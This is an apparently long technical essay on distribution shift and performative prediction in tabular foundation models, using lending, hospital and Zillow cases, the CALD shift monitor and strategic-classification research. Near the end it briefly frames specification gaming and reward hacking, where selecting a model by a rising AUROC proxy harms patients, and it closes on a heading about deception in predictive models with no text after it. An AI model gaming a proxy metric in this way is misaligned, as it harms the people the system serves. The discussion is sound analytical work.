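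The correction also needs an accurate starting score. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) reports that TabPFN's probabilities are well calibrated when the context contains equal numbers of each class, but become more biased towards the majority class as the imbalance grows. In a table with 5 per cent defaults, its estimates of default risk would therefore be too low. If the borrower's original risk was really 25 per cent, the corrected figure should be 53 per cent.

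The lender must also know the new default rate, although this year's loans may take years to finish. Under pure label shift, it can estimate the rate from the applicants alone. Suppose a simple rule flags 60 per cent of future defaulters and 10 per cent of everyone else. At a default rate of 5 per cent, it flags 12.5 per cent of borrowers. If it now flags 17.5 per cent, the new default rate r satisfies

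0.6r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.175

so r is 15 per cent. But the rule would also flag more people if new advertising had attracted riskier applicants. That would be covariate shift. The old scores would still be right, and the correction would overstate everyone's risk. A recession can break the assumption in another way, because people who lose secure jobs may not look like earlier defaulters.

### Why a PFN expects old and new rows to match

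Each table in a PFN's pretraining data comes from a single data-generating process θ, so the context and the query always follow the same distribution. The network learns to approximate ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ, which also uses the same θ for the context D and the query x.

If new applicants follow a different account, θ′, the right prediction is

∫∫ p(y | x, θ′) p(θ′ | θ) p(θ | D) dθ dθ′

The extra factor, p(θ′ | θ), describes how the world tends to change between the old rows and the new ones. Using the usual generator amounts to assuming that the world never changes. More pretraining on the same generator would bring the network closer to the first formula, which omits this factor and is therefore wrong for a lender in a recession.

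Covariate shift is a milder problem, because p(y | x) stays the same and the first formula still applies. It is still a problem because pretraining includes few queries unlike anything in the context. Even so, the statistical study *TabPFN* (2025) found that TabPFN, used as supplied, sometimes outperforms specialised methods for prediction under covariate shift.

### How much tabular foundation models lose

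Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM. They used three datasets, each with one test set from the same population as the context and another from a different one:

- In the voting data, the models predicted whether Americans in the South had voted, from a context of people in other regions.
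- In the data on lead in children's blood, the two populations differed in household poverty.
- In the data on home-equity loans, they differed in how common repayment was.

AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The largest drops were on blood lead and the smallest on voting, where the researchers lacked the computing capacity to run TabFM or LimiX. They state in the abstract that every model got worse, but mention in the results section that a few improved slightly.

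The home-equity result is hard to interpret. Pure label shift can't change the AUROC, so any fall must come from chance or from some other difference between the populations. Chance could easily explain a small fall, because the ordinary test set had only 278 borrowers, and an AUROC near 0.7 measured on so few people is typically off by about 0.03.

Loza and colleagues also compare models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on synthetic ones. This comparison should not count as evidence, because they put TabFM in the real-data group even though they describe its training data as hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

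Average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy for some groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results for TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. When the training and test data came from the same state, accuracy was 79.6 per cent on average but 66.8 per cent for the worst-served group. When the training data came from another state, the figures were 78.2 and 64.2 per cent. The change of state therefore lowered the worst-served group's accuracy by less than 3 points, but that group was already about 13 points below the average. The paper's method adapts a small number of parameters to improve accuracy for that group. With training data from another state, one version raised the group's accuracy to 76.9 per cent. Another raised it only to 68.3 per cent on average, and lowered it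 by 5 points when the training data came from Massachusetts and the test data from Michigan.

*Beyond IID* found that foundation models were weak on very large tables and unseen groups. In a regression predicting the best foundation model's rank from the properties of a dataset, only these two properties were significant, with the threshold for size set at 100,000 training rows. Foundation models also appeared weaker on tables with test rows from later dates, but this effect was no longer significant after allowing for size. Of those tables, 57 per cent had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others.

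This doesn't show that models stay accurate over time. The benchmark ranks models against one another, so if a recession hurt boosted trees and foundation models equally, their ranks would not change. The result for new groups also depends partly on data preparation. The researchers removed or replaced the column that identifies each group, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when they skipped this step. Still, several of them helped build TabPFN or TabICLv2, so they had no obvious motive to find a weakness in those models.

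### Pretraining on tables that drift

One remedy is to make the synthetic tables change over time, as Helli and colleagues did for a version of TabPFN. Their generator draws a cause-and-effect graph as usual, then picks a few of the links to vary. A second random graph takes the date as input and sets the strength of those links. The network receives the date of every row and has to predict labels for dates later than those in the context. Over about 30 million such tables, it learns to continue a change that has already begun. If the link between debt and default has grown stronger each year, it can predict a stronger link next year.

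On eight synthetic test datasets, the new version had an AUROC of 0.844 on later data, compared with 0.749 for the best rival. On ten real datasets, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.822 and 0.820. Its probabilities improved on the real data, with the average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. On test rows from the same period as the context, its AUROC was slightly lower than ordinary TabPFN's, at 0.887 compared with 0.894.

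Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real changes may be more complex than those their generator produces. A network can continue a trend only if the context contains one, so this method would not have helped a lender in February 2020. Nguyen and colleagues tested the drift-trained version on 14 other datasets and found that its accuracy on shifted data was on average 1.4 points lower than the ordinary version's. The test was harsh because three of the datasets on which it did worse were image collections converted into tables, where the shift has nothing to do with time.

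### Adjusting each prediction at the time of use

*Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* proposes DistPFN, a correction that needs neither retraining nor an estimate of the new label rate. Lee, who presented the method, lists those two needs as the main limits of earlier corrections. The standard correction multiplies the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share. DistPFN replaces the unknown new share with the model's own prediction for the row. Papernotes, a site that summarises papers, gives the formula as

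adjusted p(y) ∝ p̂(y)² / p_train(y)

where p̂ is the model's prediction and p_train is the share of each class in the context. The method substantially improved classification under label shift in tests on more than 250 datasets.

A lender should be wary of DistPFN because its formula contains no information about whether the default rate has changed. With 5 per cent defaults in the context, it raises a score of 20 per cent to 54 per cent, leaves a score of 5 per cent unchanged, and cuts a score of 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If defaults have tripled, the scores of 5 and 2 per cent should rise to 15 and 6.4 per cent. Pushing scores away from the training average helps when the task is to choose the right class and the model favours the majority class too strongly, but it can make the probabilities worse for a lender setting interest rates. A second version, DistPFN-T, varies the strength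 of the adjustment but also relies on the model's own predictions.

### CALD, a monitor for unlabelled data

Users could also leave the model alone and try to find out when to stop trusting it. Nguyen and colleagues' monitor, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), attempts this before anyone knows the labels of the new rows. It works in six steps:

1. Set aside some labelled past cases that are not in the context. These are the anchor.
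2. Take a batch of other past cases, ignore their labels and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Fine-tune the decoder, the last part of the network, for a few steps with two aims: to predict the anchor's true labels, and to contradict the predictions just recorded.
4. Record the remaining loss on the anchor, λ, then restore the original decoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with K batches of past cases, to learn which values of λ are normal.
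6. Do the same with a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if its λ falls in the lowest share α of the normal values.

A low loss, λ, is a warning sign that the new applicants differ from the anchor. The decoder is forced to reverse its predictions for the new applicants. If they are very different from the anchor, it can do so without affecting its predictions for the anchor, and λ falls. If they resemble the anchor, those predictions are spoiled too, and λ stays high.

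When there has been no shift, the probability of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

This is because the new λ is then drawn from the same source as the other K, so it is equally likely to land in any position among them. With α = 0.05 and the 50 batches that the researchers used, the limit on the false alarm rate is about 7 per cent, so a bank that ran the test every week could get three or four false alarms a year. The guarantee also requires the user to fix all the settings in advance. For their main results, the researchers chose the learning rate using data they knew to be shifted, so the guarantee does not cover those results, though a fixed rate performed about as well on average.

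They also prove that the expected λ is lower under shift than without it, but only if the shift is severe enough. They estimated the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it. But in nine of the ten they found the interference between the two aims that the proof relies on, so the explanation may be right even where the theorem doesn't apply.

The table gives results for the seven datasets that were originally tables. The researchers count a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points.

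| Dataset | Change in accuracy, in points | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

CALD caught the disastrous shift every time and the serious one in most batches. But on the two datasets closest to a bank's work, credit default and bank marketing, the TabPFN version raised an alarm almost every time even when the shift reduced accuracy only slightly. The bound does not prevent this, because it limits false alarms only when the inputs have not shifted. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor of this type can avoid the problem. A shift is harmful if it brings in more of the cases the model gets wrong,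 but the monitor also reacts to changes among the cases the model gets right.

The other seven datasets were images and texts converted into tables, and the shifts in five of them were harmful. The TabICL version detected each of the five at least 99 per cent of the time. The TabPFN version detected one of them, in medical images from new hospitals, only 19 per cent of the time. The 15 simpler detectors in the comparison did no better overall, and several raised alarms almost regardless of whether the shift was harmful.

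### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Nguyen and colleagues exclude concept shift from what CALD can detect, and no cleverer monitor of the same data could include it. Suppose the same kinds of people apply for loans as before, so that p(x) is unchanged, but each of them is now three times as likely to default. A monitor without labels has only the applicants' details and the model's predictions, and those predictions depend on nothing but the details and the old context. Everything it receives has the same distribution as in a normal year. Therefore

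P(alarm | concept shift, same p(x)) = P(alarm | no shift)

For CALD with the settings above, that is at most 7 per cent. The simple rule flagged 12.5 per cent of applicants before the change and would flag the same share after it.

An input monitor may catch concept shift by luck if the inputs change at the same time, as when a recession also lowers applicants' incomes. Otherwise the lender needs repayment outcomes to detect it. Missed first payments show up within weeks, but they are few and noisy, so the lender has to decide how strongly to react to them.

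### Upstart and the economy

Upstart runs a US lending platform that uses machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Partner banks, credit unions and investors provide most of the money. The models are conventional predictive models that Upstart trains on repayments from its own platform.

Upstart's business shrank sharply as interest rates rose in 2022. The company reported that revenue in the last quarter of that year fell 52 per cent from a year earlier, to $147 million, and that loans on its platform fell 62 per cent, to $1.5 billion. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, blamed the fastest rate rises in several decades and the end of federal stimulus payments, which he compared to a simulated recession for the company's borrowers (Upstart, 2023).

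If he is right about the stimulus, the company faced concept shift. Suppose one type of borrower had a 4 per cent risk of default while the payments lasted and a 10 per cent risk without them. A model fitted to loans from the stimulus period would predict 4 per cent, and nothing in a later applicant's file would show that the figure was out of date. If the table had included a column for stimulus payments, the same event would have been covariate shift, since only the values in that column would have changed and p(y | x) would have stayed the same. The shift would then have been visible, but the model would still have had few past borrowers without payments to learn from.

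Shareholders made a different claim in a suit filed in May 2022. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they alleged that Upstart had not disclosed that its model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates, which affect the price at which loans can be sold. This allegation concerns the market for loans more than the prediction of defaults. The fall in lending doesn't settle either question. When rates rise, investors want higher returns and fewer people want to borrow, so lending would have fallen even if the model had predicted defaults perfectly.

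In 2025 the company had the opposite problem. It launched Model 22 in early May. On its second-quarter call, Upstart (2025) attributed to the model most of a rise in its conversion rate, the share of applications that end in a loan, from 19 to 24 per cent. In the third quarter the rate fell to 20.6 per cent, even though applications reached their highest level in more than three years. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) put lending at $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts had expected.

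The company's statements don't quite agree. In the press release from Upstart (2025), Girouard said its AI platform was "performing exactly as designed". On the call with analysts (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025), he said of the model's response to economic signals, "I think maybe overreacting", and added that this was better than reacting too little. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said the model had tightened credit while some risk signals were high, and that part of the reaction was due to sampling and measurement error. But he also said the company had knowingly chosen to be a little more conservative early in the quarter. An analyst at Jefferies, quoted by American Banker, found the explanation confusing.

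Upstart said that its model may have over-reacted. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) goes further, alleging that Model 22 in particular "frequently overreacted" and that the company misled investors about that model's accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes the case as at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms.

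Gu's explanation is plausible, and the label-shift correction shows how such an error could arise. Suppose a lender re-estimates the default rate every month from 2,000 borrowers. If the true rate stays at 5 per cent, the estimate will typically be wrong by about half a percentage point. In a month when the estimate is 5.5 per cent, the correction multiplies everyone's odds of default by 1.11. A borrower's estimated risk then rises from 9.5 to 10.4 per cent and exceeds the lender's 10 per cent limit, although nothing in the economy has changed. Averaging over six months would more than halve the error, but the lender would be slower to notice a real recession. Upstart said it had found ways to cut the measurement error by about half.

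### Failure of competence or failure of alignment

Most failures under distribution shift are failures of competence, in which the model does the intended task badly. For example, a loan-default model might estimate a borrower's risk of default at 20 per cent when it is 46 per cent. The lender still wants the model to predict that risk, but more accurately.

Asking whether a better optimiser would have done more harm is more useful than treating the data as part of the specification. If the data were part of it, the specification would be at fault in the lender's case, because past loans were a poor stand-in for future ones. But every model learns from the past, so every forecast that later proved wrong because conditions had changed would also be an alignment failure, and the term would no longer help anyone choose a remedy.

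Choosing the model with the best test score can be a mistake when the test data come from conditions that are about to end. For example, a lender might compare two models in 2021 on a random sample of that year's loans. One model was fitted to ten years of data that included a recession, and the other only to loans from the stimulus period. The second scores better because it has learned how rarely people default while they receive stimulus payments, but it does worse than the first once the payments stop. Searching harder for the best score on this test would therefore lead to a worse choice. Testing the models on loans from a different period would expose the problem.

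The available evidence suggests that this reversal is uncommon for tabular foundation models. In Loza and colleagues' three datasets, models that scored better on the familiar population also tended to score better on the new one. Earlier work had found the same for conventional models. Helli and colleagues' drift-trained network is a small exception, because it was slightly less accurate on the old period but better calibrated on the later one.

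Upstart's third quarter of 2025 could reflect a failure of competence or of specification. The model misjudged the state of the economy, which is a failure of competence if the cause was sampling error. But the company also said that the loans it did make were performing very well and that its models were better than ever at separating good borrowers from bad. If its developers scored the models only on such measures, needlessly rejecting an applicant would not have lowered the score, and greater caution could have looked like an improvement. To determine which failure occurred, an outsider would need to know how the company scored its models that summer and whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

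## Predictions that change what they predict

Some shifts in the data happen because people act on a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. A recession, by contrast, makes borrowers riskier whether or not the lender uses a model.

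Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the lender picks. Without that assumption, "the best model" can mean two things. Write

loss(f, g) = average loss of model f on the data that arise when people act on model g

Model f is performatively stable if no other model h does better on the data that f brings about:

loss(f, f) ≤ loss(h, f)

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

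loss(f, f) ≤ loss(h, h)

### A stable model and an optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. The same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose two equally large groups of small firms borrow at the same interest rate, and 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other default. The lender then adopts a model that predicts a risk of 0.5 + a for the first group and 0.5 − a for the second, and sets interest rates to match. The new rates change the true risks to

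0.7 + 0.2a and 0.3 − 0.2a

The lender learns a = 0.2 from the old records. The higher rate raises defaults in the riskier group to 74 per cent, so the next model learns a = 0.24, which raises defaults to 74.8 per cent. With repeated retraining, defaults settle at 75 per cent, where the prediction matches the outcome.

| Model | Predicted risk, riskier group | Actual risk, riskier group | Average squared error |
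|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (a = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal (a = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lower error even though its predictions are wrong. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, and the interest rates then push them further apart, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. More of the riskier firms default as a result. The example does not require the model to have this effect as a goal, and whether training could produce such a goal is a separate question.

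Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, as squared error does here, and if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are also close together. If the conditions for convergence fail, a lender may keep retraining without ever reaching a stable model.

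Acting on predictions can cause trouble through four mechanisms, which need different remedies.

| Mechanism | What acting on the prediction changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic response | The inputs | Applicants close credit cards to raise their scores |
| Selective labels | Which outcomes anyone records | A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | The outcome | Doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast |
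| Adverse selection | Which deals go through | Owners sell only when the offer is too high |

### Applicants who respond to the score

*Strategic Classification* (2015) describes the first mechanism as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant then changes his or her features, at a cost, to get a better result. If f is the score, c the cost of changing features x to x′, and λ the weight of that cost, the contestant picks the x′ that maximises

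f(x′) − λ c(x, x′)

Jury wants a classifier that still gives the right answers after these changes. Finding one is computationally intractable in general, but feasible for a natural class of cost functions.

For example, suppose a lender wants applicants whose scores would be at least 600 without gaming. Some applicants can easily add 30 points by gaming the score, and others only 10.

| Cut-off | Lowest honest score that passes, if applicants can add 30 | If they can add 10 |
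|---|---|---|
| 600 | 570 | 590 |
| 630 | 600 | 620 |

Raising the cut-off to 630 keeps out everyone below 600. But it shuts out people in the second group with honest scores from 600 to 619 and forces people in the first group with honest scores from 600 to 629 to inflate their scores. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds the same conflict in a general model. The classifier that serves the institution best puts a heavy burden on individuals and can increase unfairness when some groups find it harder to adapt.

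Some of the changes applicants make in response to a credit model are good for the lender. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes improvement, which changes both the true attribute and the observed feature, from gaming, which changes only the feature. Paying off debts makes an applicant safer to lend to, whereas closing two unused cards only makes the applicant look safer.

Improvement of this kind causes covariate shift. More applicants have low debts, but such applicants are as safe as before, so the model still predicts their risk accurately. Gaming causes concept shift, because applicants with few open cards are now riskier than such applicants used to be.

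*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) is more favourable to strict cut-offs. In its model, a firm that anticipates people's responses sets a stricter cut-off, which leads both qualified and unqualified applicants to improve instead of gaming. The earlier work on social cost was more pessimistic, partly because it focused on people who could only game. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* cites a result that a lender can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. A lender may therefore do better to remove an easily changed feature, such as the number of open credit cards, than to raise its cut-off.

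### Altered applications and prior-fitted networks

*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests tabular foundation models on data that people alter in response to a model's scores. When applicants respond this way to a prior-fitted network, the context still contains honest past rows, but the queries contain altered ones. Pretraining included no tables with this mismatch.

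Their remedy, the Strategic Prior-data Fitted Network (SPN), changes the context and leaves the network's parameters alone:

1. Take a set of labelled past rows.
2. For each row, compute how that person would have altered it in response to the network's scores.
3. Put the altered row next to the original, with the same label.
4. Run the ordinary network, here TabPFN, with these pairs as its context.

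The paper's illustration pairs a row containing the values 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3 with an altered version containing 0.4, 1.0 and −0.1. The network can then learn from the context that the altered values go with the same outcome.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on honest test rows and then with 80 per cent of the rows altered.

| Method | Adult income | Credit default | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
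| XGBoost | 89.8 → 83.6 | 77.4 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 74.1 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 91.0 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 74.8 | 79.2 → 73.1 |
| SPN | 89.9 → 89.8 | 80.1 → 80.3 | 77.9 → 77.7 |

Manipulation barely reduced SPN's accuracy on any of the seven datasets, but SPN lost up to 1.3 points of accuracy on unmanipulated rows. It was also fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how people would respond. Its accuracy fell by about 1.2 points when the simulated responses covered only some of the features that people changed.

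TabPFN-2.5 beat XGBoost on six of the seven datasets before the rows were manipulated, but on only two afterward. A bank that chose between them using unmanipulated data could easily pick the model that is easier for applicants to game.

The comparison favours SPN, because it alone received altered rows in its context. XGBoost might recover just as well if trained on the same rows. The manipulation was also simulated, and the labels stayed fixed, so every change was gaming rather than real improvement. SPN computes people's responses to the uncorrected network, whereas real applicants would respond to the corrected one, and a lender might need several rounds of correction to reach a stable model.

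Lv and colleagues attribute the damage to the prior the network learned in pretraining, and argue that some of the error is irreducible. However, the bound in their proof shrinks towards zero as the number of rows from the altered population grows. SPN also recovers most of the accuracy with the same parameters, and therefore the same learned prior. This suggests that the problem is less serious than they argue, and that the network handles altered tables well enough once it has examples of them.

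### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a model puts the default risk of freelancers at 20 per cent when it is really 6 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. The lender grants no loans to freelancers, so next year's table includes none, and retraining can't correct the mistake. The model may still look excellent on the loans the lender did grant.

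The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the model puts a group's risk at 6 per cent when it is 20 per cent, the lender grants the loans, and the defaults appear in its records. A lender that keeps retraining its model will therefore tend to correct underestimates of risk but keep overestimates.

The records can also mislead about people who did get loans. Suppose a loan officer interviewed 100 freelancers and approved the 20 who seemed most reliable, of whom 5 per cent defaulted. The other 80 would have defaulted at a rate of 25 per cent. If the table leaves out the officer's impressions, a model will learn that freelancers have a 5 per cent risk. A lender that then approves all similar applicants will have a default rate of

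0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

A prior-fitted network has no special protection, because its context is the same table of granted loans. It could report high uncertainty about freelancers if the table contains none, but nothing in the second table shows that the officer had selected them.

Hospitals face a similar problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, such as some with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. If the technology improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it. Unlike the lender, the hospital records what happens to the people it refuses, but the refusal may lower their chance of survival.

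### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can harm patients and still pass the usual test of accuracy. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

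The following numbers, invented for illustration, show the effect for 50 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing tumours: survival | Fast-growing tumours: survival | Survivors out of 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 60 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70% | 30% | 50 | 0.70 |

Ten more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the two groups.

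van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital keeps it for those with good forecasts, the AUROC can't fall, even though withdrawing the treatment does harm. The result doesn't depend on how anyone fitted the model or how accurate it was on past data, so it covers boosted trees and foundation models alike. In simulations, the AUROC of a harmful model sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The evidence is theoretical, with no data from real patients, but the practice it describes exists. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

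A second theorem concerns calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. The model predicted 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but after deployment only 30 per cent survived, so a calibration check would have revealed a change. A model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no one's treatment, or only treatment that has no effect. A model that improves care must therefore also become miscalibrated.

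Retraining would remove the warning. The new model would predict 30 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from them, and 30 per cent would survive. Perdomo and colleagues would call this model stable, but it does as much harm as the first.

A helpful model can also appear to get worse when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of high-risk patients and 10 per cent of low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors halve the rate in the high-risk group by treating it. If the groups are equally large, the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that monitors only the AUROC might withdraw a model that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain poor results like those of the first Epic sepsis model. That seems unlikely for the Epic model, since it mostly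 raised alerts after doctors had begun to act.

Some prophecies change how an outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these operative. For example, doctors may withdraw care from a patient who would have died anyway. The records would look the same if care would have saved the patient, so doctors can't tell from them which forecasts were right.

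### Owners who know more than the buyer's model

In adverse selection, the other party to a deal knows something the model doesn't and acts on its errors. Suppose a company values houses with a model that is equally often 30,000 too high and 30,000 too low. It offers the predicted value, and owners, who know what their houses are worth, sell only at or above true value. For a house worth 300,000, the offer is either 330,000 or 270,000. Owners accept the first and refuse the second, so

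E[offer − value] = 0

E[offer − value | owner accepts] = 30,000

The valuations are right on average, yet the company overpays by 30,000 on every house it buys. It would break even if it cut every offer by 30,000, but nobody would sell if it cut them further. To make a profit, it needs owners who will accept less than their house is worth in return for a quick sale. If owners would accept 40,000 less, the company could cut its offers by 10,000, to 320,000 and 260,000. Both kinds of owner would then sell, and the company would make an average of 10,000 a house.

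The loss depends on the size of the errors and on what owners know, so a foundation model with equally large errors would cause the same loss, and a more accurate one would cause a smaller loss. Average accuracy is still a poor guide to the size of the loss. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of the Zestimate, the company's public valuation model, as 2.65 per cent for homes on the market and 7.26 per cent for others. On a house worth $300,000, an error of 7.26 per cent is almost $22,000. Neither figure measures the model's error on the houses whose owners would accept its price.

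### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the US property website, also bought houses directly, then renovated and resold them through its Zillow Offers business. It set its prices with an algorithm and advice from pricing analysts. The case predates tabular foundation models.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it expected to sell them for. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter, and Zillow later reported a loss of $881 million for the year. The Real Deal (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest.

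The company mainly blamed forecasting problems. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The business depended on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead, according to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. On this account, the failure was mostly one of competence in a changing market.

Zillow had at first given a different reason, blaming a shortage of labour when it paused new offers in October (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). A backlog would have delayed sales and left the company exposed to price changes for longer, but it doesn't explain why Zillow had paid too much.

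Shareholders who sued Zillow blamed people more than the algorithm. According to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), they alleged that the company started "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster after falling behind its rivals, and that staff added up to 7 per cent to the algorithm's offers.

Adverse selection has the weakest direct support. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* reports that a co-founder of Opendoor blamed it, but Opendoor competed with Zillow. The timing also suggests that it wasn't the main cause. Owners had always been free to refuse low offers, but the segment's losses rose from about $118 million in the first half of 2021 to $422 million in the third quarter alone.

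These explanations can all be partly right. In the worked example, adding 7 per cent of the house's value to each offer raises the offers to 351,000 and 291,000. Owners still accept only the higher one, and the overpayment grows from 30,000 to 51,000. Researchers could measure the part due to adverse selection by looking up the sale prices of houses whose owners turned Zillow down and sold to someone else. If those prices were mostly above Zillow's offers, and the houses Zillow bought were worth less at the time of purchase than it paid, then owners were selecting the offers that were too high.

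The courts did not settle the question. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed as a class action, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Zillow then agreed to pay $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The suit concerned what the company had told investors, so the settlement is poor evidence about why the houses lost money.

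### Who is gaming the specification

An applicant who closes two credit cards to pass a credit check scores well on the lender's specification but defeats its purpose. This is specification gaming in the broad sense, done by the applicant rather than the model. The model learned a real pattern from records that hadn't been gamed, and the applicant then exploited it. The term therefore applies to the whole system of lender, model and applicants. Lowering the model's loss on the old records won't stop the gaming. The lender has to change which features it uses, how easily people can alter them, or what it does with the score.

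"Gaming" here means defeating the lender's intent, which someone can do without doing anything wrong. Closing an unused card is legal, and a qualified applicant facing the cut-off of 630 has no other quick way to get a loan. One fair objection to the term is that it blames people for responding sensibly to a rule that may be arbitrary.

The word fits the house owner less well, since she changes nothing about her house and only accepts a good offer. The buyer specified small errors across all houses but needed small errors on the houses it would end up owning, which is intent misspecification. A more accurate model would usually reduce the loss, so plain inaccuracy is also a large part of the problem.

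The doctors in the radiotherapy example follow the forecasts in good faith, so nobody is gaming anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise warns against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. But if a hospital tries several such models and keeps the one with the highest AUROC after deployment, it may select a model that harms patients. The selection process would then be reward hacking, because AUROC, the proxy, would rise while survival fell.

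### Remedies and their costs

A lender can fill in missing outcomes by granting some loans at random to people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 50 freelancers whose predicted risk is 20 per cent. About 10 will default if the model is right, but only about 3 if their true risk is 6 per cent. The chance of seeing 3 or fewer defaults when the model is right is below 1 per cent, so even this small test is informative. If each default costs 5,000, the test costs about 50,000 when the model is right, minus the interest from those who repay. The borrowers who default are also left with debt and damaged credit records.

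For clinical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns some caregivers access to the model. Comparing their patients with those of the other caregivers shows whether access improved outcomes, which accuracy scores cannot measure. Such trials are expensive and sometimes impractical. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital can distort the result.

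Developers can also build a model that predicts the outcome under each possible decision. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would estimate that treatment adds 20 percentage points to survival for fast-growing tumours and nothing for slow-growing ones, and the hospital would treat the patients who benefit. However, a hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of untreated patients, so it can't estimate the difference from its own data, whichever model it uses. It needs a trial, or records from places where doctors treated only some patients and wrote down everything that influenced the choice.

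In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) study cases in which predictions affect outcomes but not inputs, so their result doesn't cover applicants who alter their inputs. They prove that in these cases a single predictor can support the best decision rule for many competing objectives. A hospital could therefore, in principle, change its priorities without a new model.

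*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor forecast would then count for more. This leaves less data to learn from, and those patients may differ from the rest, since doctors presumably had a reason to keep treating them.

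## Goals, inner optimisation and deception in models that only predict

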